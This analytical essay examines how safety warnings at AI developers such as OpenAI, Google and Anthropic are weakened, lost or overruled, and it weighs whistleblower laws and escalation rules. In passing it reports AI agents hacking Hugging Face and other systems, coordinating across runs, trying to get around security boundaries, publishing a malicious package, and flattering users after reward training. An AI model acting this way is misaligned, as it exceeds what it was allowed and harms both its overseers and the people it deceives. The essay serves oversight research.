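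The favorable metrics were also a poor guide to this fault. OpenAI had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, which it later thought had probably made the model more agreeable. In the trial, it took users' approval as evidence that the update was good. People often like flattery, so flattery can easily be counted as an improvement in a trial that measures whether they like a model. A larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the same mistake.

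Afterwards the company promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even if the metrics looked good. That promise was about what reaches customers, but the two employees who emailed the executives were worried about tests inside the company.

### Resignations and silence

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

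Robinson objected to the company's basic method of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the passage and adds that he pointed to the Hugging Face breach. He wanted safeguards on the level of the nuclear industry's, as the title of Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) indicates. Freudenburg might have found that standard less reassuring than Robinson did, because nuclear plants were among the organizations he worried about.

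These passages are about a strategy that OpenAI's leaders chose openly, not a particular warning that went missing. If Robinson is right about the strategy, it would weaken even a warning that reaches them intact, because a company that expects to learn from its failures has less reason to stop for one that has not happened yet.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), left in May 2024 after long disagreements with the company's leaders. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). His concerns had reached the leaders, since he had been arguing with them directly.

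Public resignations are likely to make overruling look more common than it is. Someone who argues with the chief executive and loses knows what happened and has a story that newspapers want, but an engineer may never find out that a manager two levels up softened their report.

Warnings that nobody voices are even harder to document. The best recent evidence that OpenAI staff may be keeping quiet comes from three members of its safety staff whom the company dismissed around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they wrote in a joint letter that the dismissals, and what people were saying about them, had made colleagues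 "afraid to speak" up.

OpenAI said the three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said the company had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

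The three have an obvious interest in having their version believed, and people outside the company cannot tell which account is right. This may not matter much for whether employees stay silent, because an employee who believes that OpenAI punished people for being open with outsiders has a reason to keep quiet even if that belief is mistaken. It is not known whether anyone has withheld a safety warning since then.

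### Google, Anthropic and Meta

The closest match to Freudenburg's filter may be a case at Google. In April 2023 The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed the company's AI products had recommended against launching its chatbot, Bard, because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Two people told the newspaper that the director of the review group had removed this recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. If they were right, one person weakened the written warning before it reached the people who would decide. The director replied that reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks to the list.

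In the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four incidents, including one in which a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. To sort these cases into the four outcomes, we would need a record of which employees foresaw the danger and whom they told, as well as what the models did.

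Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. In his farewell letter, quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not specify why he was leaving, so the letter could reflect an overruled warning or no warning.

OpenAI dominates this record partly because so much about it has become public, through its own reports, leaks and former employees. A developer that published little and had no leaks would look better without being any safer. Successful warnings are probably missing from the record too. OpenAI had to explain why GPT-6.1 Astra was late, which is how the public learned that researchers' concerns had delayed it. A warning that led to a quiet fix would rarely make the news. Counting the known cases therefore cannot show which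 developer handles warnings best or which of the four failures is most common.

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) face the same difficulty in *Deviant Machines*. They compare theories from criminology and safety science with 18 incidents involving AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face and the four incidents at Anthropic. Because they could study only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, they conclude only that the theories plausibly apply, and do not claim to have tested what caused the incidents.

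Most of their analysis is about why agents break rules, but they also consider the companies around the agents, drawing on Vaughan's normalization of deviance and on the British sociologist Barry Turner. Turner described an "incubation period" before disasters, in which warnings accumulate and nobody recognizes them. The six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in fit this description well. Turner's idea covers more than Freudenburg's attenuation, because warnings can go unrecognized even when nobody has softened them. In June, for example, the on-call staff had the message board in front of them and did not understand what it meant.

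More of the record may still come out. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. After Challenger, outsiders learned where in the chain the warning had stopped because the Rogers commission questioned engineers and managers in public hearings. No inquiry has yet publicly questioned the team that saw the agents in May.

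## Can reporting rules and direct channels keep warnings intact?

Reporting rules can help a warning get through, but they have to address the reason it would otherwise fail. If warnings get lost on the way up, a company needs shorter routes to the top. If some dangers are no team's responsibility, it has to decide in advance who deals with them. If staff keep quiet, it has to make speaking up safer. These measures don't do much about executives who hear a warning and reject it.

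### Going around the chain

A direct channel lets a warning reach senior decision makers without passing through the levels of management in between. It could be an email to the chief executive or a meeting where engineers brief the board.

An invented example, which is this reference's own, shows how much such a route can add. Freudenburg's chain of seven links left a correlation of 0.082 between what a specialist knows and what the director knows. Suppose the director also gets a note straight from the specialist. It is hurried and full of jargon, so its correlation with what the specialist knows is only 0.5. If the errors in the two versions are independent and the director weights them as well as possible, the combined correlation *R* is given by

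*R*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2*a*²*b*²) / (1 − *a*²*b*²)

where *a* is the chain's correlation and *b* is the note's. With 0.082 and 0.5, *R* comes to about 0.50. The note alone would have given 0.50 too, so nearly all the information comes from the direct route. Shortening the chain also helps. With two links instead of seven (0.49), the chain and the note together would give about 0.63.

The errors would not be independent if the same nervous manager edited both versions. A direct channel also carries only what somebody decides to send. OpenAI's on-call staff thought they had dealt with the June alert, so they probably would not have written to the board about it.

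OpenAI's own channel is only partly direct. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets anyone working for the company take a safety concern to the Compliance team, anonymously if they like, through a service called the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and may then pass the concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that advises them on risk) or to the board's safety committee. Staff can therefore bypass an unhelpful manager, but Compliance decides who else receives the concern.

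### Deciding who owns a danger

A direct channel would not have saved the Air New Zealand flight, because no one person knew enough to raise the alarm. When no one is responsible for a danger, there need to be rules about who must act. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised such rules in a new protocol for escalating concerns to someone with more authority to act on them.

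The protocol is meant to list and grade by severity the kinds of behavior that staff must escalate, such as agents coordinating across separate runs or trying to get around a security boundary. It will also name the teams that must take part in the response and settle who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. OpenAI put all this under "Changes made", but wrote much of it in the future tense.

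A stricter rule applies to alerts from the monitors that read models' reasoning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule would have required them to justify continuing.

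It is less clear that the rule would have covered the June alert, which came from an ordinary cybersecurity tool and might not have counted as severe. The May sighting came from people, so whether the rule covered it would have depended on the list of behaviors to escalate. That list seems well chosen, since it includes the coordination between agents that the team saw.

OpenAI already had a plan for safety incidents, which its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes. Employees could escalate a possible incident, and staff would then decide whether it qualified, grade its severity and notify the right teams. A plan like this can fail at the first step if nobody recognizes strange behavior by agents as a safety incident. Naming the behaviors in advance should help with those OpenAI has already seen, but less with new ones.

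In September 2026 OpenAI added a process for telling the public about misbehaving models. Any employee may flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, have no such deadline. Employees who want an incident disclosed and are overruled can go to senior leadership.

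This should make it harder for an incident to stay in one team's files. The earliest of the six cases OpenAI published that day dated from the previous October. But the deadlines apply only to publication, so a team could meet them without fixing anything.

The process also followed a case in which the information may have reached OpenAI's leaders intact. The company's agents had filled a German wiki, and Reuters reported that its leaders had known for weeks and said nothing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI denied a further claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, Gizmodo reported. If Reuters was right, the public would not have found out any sooner with better internal reporting.

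### Making it safer to speak

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that companies such as OpenAI stifled criticism and had retaliated against people who raised concerns, according to The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. Their requests included an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators.

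California has since made part of this compulsory. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies its main reporting duties to "large frontier developers". These are companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a danger. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses.

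The monthly update matters because the person who raised a concern is often best placed to notice that it has stalled. The quarterly briefing is a direct channel of a sort, but it is slow. OpenAI staff first saw the message board about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, so a report filed the day they saw it could lawfully have reached the directors only after the attack.

The law is also narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out an engineer who happens to notice something odd. The danger they report must be catastrophic, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They can also report a breach of the act itself. People who saw agents leaving each other notes in May had little reason to expect a catastrophe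 on that scale, and a tester who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had even less.

Protection against retaliation is stronger. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge deciding whether to temporarily block a dismissal must consider the "chilling effect" on colleagues.

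OpenAI's policy is broader than the law in one respect, since anyone working there can use the anonymous line. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive that any leading developer had published. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists legal duties that the policy leaves out, including the monthly updates and quarterly briefings, and notes that the policy doesn't explain how employees could appeal an outcome they disagree with. OpenAI must follow the law regardless, but employees who read only the policy would not learn about the missing duties.

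AIWI warns employees that people who first reported internally make up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This figure doesn't show how risky internal reporting is. If nearly everyone tells their own company first, nearly all retaliation cases will involve people who did so, even if retaliation is rare.

European law protects more people. According to Koivula and Koch's guide, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive covers contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 employees must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People may go straight to the authorities instead. They may also go public if nobody acts on their report in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

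This protection began to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act explicitly on August 2, 2026, less than three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The European Commission's AI Office had already opened an anonymous reporting tool, but before that date its users had no automatic protection from retaliation for reporting breaches of the act, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes. National laws may still lag behind. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one its developer used only internally, and Koivula and Koch think it unclear whether the directive protects someone who reports a risk from such a model.

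Employees may give less weight to their legal rights than to what they see happen to colleagues. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team (Korbak, Balesni and Wang) for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling information but did not say what the information was or who received it, according to *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

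If OpenAI's account of the dismissals is accurate, they should not worry anyone who uses the official channels. The company's policy protects people who report internally or to a public authority, and lists unauthorized disclosure to other outsiders as misconduct. SB 53 does not protect reports to an outside research group either.

In practice, employees may find it hard to tell a leak from a permitted disclosure. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the Hugging Face incident, so its staff had to tell METR something. An employee who is unsure whether a frank answer to an invited reviewer counts as a leak will probably say less, which will make the review worse. OpenAI could reduce this fear with little effort by writing down what staff may tell such reviewers.

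### What other developers promise

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a document on how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the company does not mention the subject, and 75% means it covers the subject well and in detail. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

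One criterion is whether a company reports risks to senior management and the board. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 75%, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 50%, the Korean company Naver 10%, and xAI and Cohere 0%. A good score for formal reports did not always come with a good score for letting staff speak up, as four of the companies show.

| | Reports to senior management and board | Speaking up | Board committee on risk |
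|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 90% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 25% | 90% |
| G42 | 50% | 90% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 0% | 75% | 10% or less |

Stelling and colleagues scored only what each company promised in its framework, not what it did. OpenAI scored 25% for speaking up partly because its promise not to retaliate is in a separate policy on raising concerns, not in its framework. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had also helped G42 write its framework.

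OpenAI scored 75% for reporting, but its leaders still missed the message board a few months later. It earned the score with formal reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Such reports reliably bring test results to leaders, but nobody would think to include something odd they noticed during a training run.

The scores describe frameworks from 2025, and some have changed since. Anthropic replaced the policy scored here in February 2026. Under the old version, staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, that the company was breaking it. Complaints about that officer could go to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. The reporting channel was limited in scope, because a new danger that broke no existing rule might not have counted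 as a breach.

Google DeepMind had published much less. Its framework referred only to unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and AIWI found in January 2026 that the company had not published its whistleblowing policy. It may still have good channels, since Google is a large company with long-established procedures, but outsiders cannot check them. The Bard case suggests why that matters. If the director of the review group did soften the reviewers' recommendation, the reviewers needed a way to send the original to someone above her.

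### Could more reporting make things worse?

A company that encourages reports will get more of them, which may make serious ones harder to find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that monitors raise 200 severe alerts a week and one is real. At 30 minutes each, checking them takes 100 hours, and staff soon learn that nearly all alerts are false. They will be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly, including the real one, or to make the monitors less sensitive.

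Grading reports by severity helps, as long as somebody regularly checks a sample of those graded as minor. More reports can also make a danger easier to see. The signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in May, June and early July were each fairly easy to explain away, but anyone who had read all three together would have seen agents repeatedly organizing themselves. Having one team read the reports together therefore matters more than the number of reports.

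Every committee, hotline and summary also adds a link to the chain. An employee's concern at OpenAI may pass through Compliance and a group of experts before it reaches the board's safety committee. If the correlation between what each step receives and what it passes on were 0.7, the correlation after three steps would be 0.34, little better than in an ordinary chain of managers.

Warnings are damaged when a summary replaces the original, and companies can avoid this by sending directors both. A director can then read the summary and open the original if something looks wrong. SB 53 moves toward this by requiring companies to share "the disclosures and responses" with directors, which on a plain reading means more than a count or a summary. It helps even more if the person who raised the concern can answer the directors' questions.

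Finally, a company can count reports instead of acting on them, much as Freudenburg's safety departments counted regulations. It would be easier to measure whether OpenAI meets its six-day deadline than whether anyone fixed the fault. But a company could track how many reports led to a change and ask the people who made them whether they agree the matter is closed.

Drills would test the system more directly. Nvidia promises regular safety drills in its framework, and Stelling and colleagues gave the framework the highest score on escalation for this reason. A developer could plant a made-up warning sign with an ordinary engineer and time how long the news takes to reach someone who can stop the run. But drills only help if the organization acts on the results, which organizations in Alaska failed to do before the Exxon Valdez spill.

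### When the people in charge say no

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring already had a direct channel, and the executives still prioritized the schedule. A faster or more anonymous channel would have delivered the same message to the same people.

OpenAI's policy offers little more in such a case. When someone escalates a safety concern, Compliance asks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. If so, the matter can end there. This is reasonable up to a point, because a company could not function if every employee had a veto, and many rejected warnings are presumably wrong. But the review is poor at catching bad judgment, even though it is good at catching warnings that were lost on the way to the decision-makers.

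Taking the warning outside the company can bring in people with different interests. An executive who would tell an employee that there is no time may hesitate to tell a state attorney general the same thing. SB 53 protects covered employees who take such a warning to the attorney general, if it meets the law's high threshold. But the act caps fines at $1 million per violation and gives the state no power to stop a training run. Outside disclosure can also reveal security flaws to attackers before anyone has fixed them. And if managers expect rejected warnings to end up in the newspapers, they may discourage staff from putting warnings in writing, which would make attenuation worse.

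Normally, a person with a warning must persuade executives to stop work. If a safety team can stop a run itself, as a junior sailor can stop flights on an aircraft carrier, the executives must decide to restart it and take responsibility for doing so. OpenAI has given the responders it pages for severe alerts a similar power. For larger decisions, its Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and Stelling and colleagues note that the company's leaders can decide without it. The board's safety committee can reverse the leaders' decision only if it hears about it.

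The value of a halt also depends on how the decision to restart is made. OpenAI had already interrupted its hacking evaluations in early July, and restarted them on July 7 without understanding what the agents had been doing. Whoever approves a restart should therefore have to read the original warnings and give written reasons for going ahead. Executives could still overrule the safety team, but they would have to explain why the danger was acceptable, and a deadline would be a weak reason.
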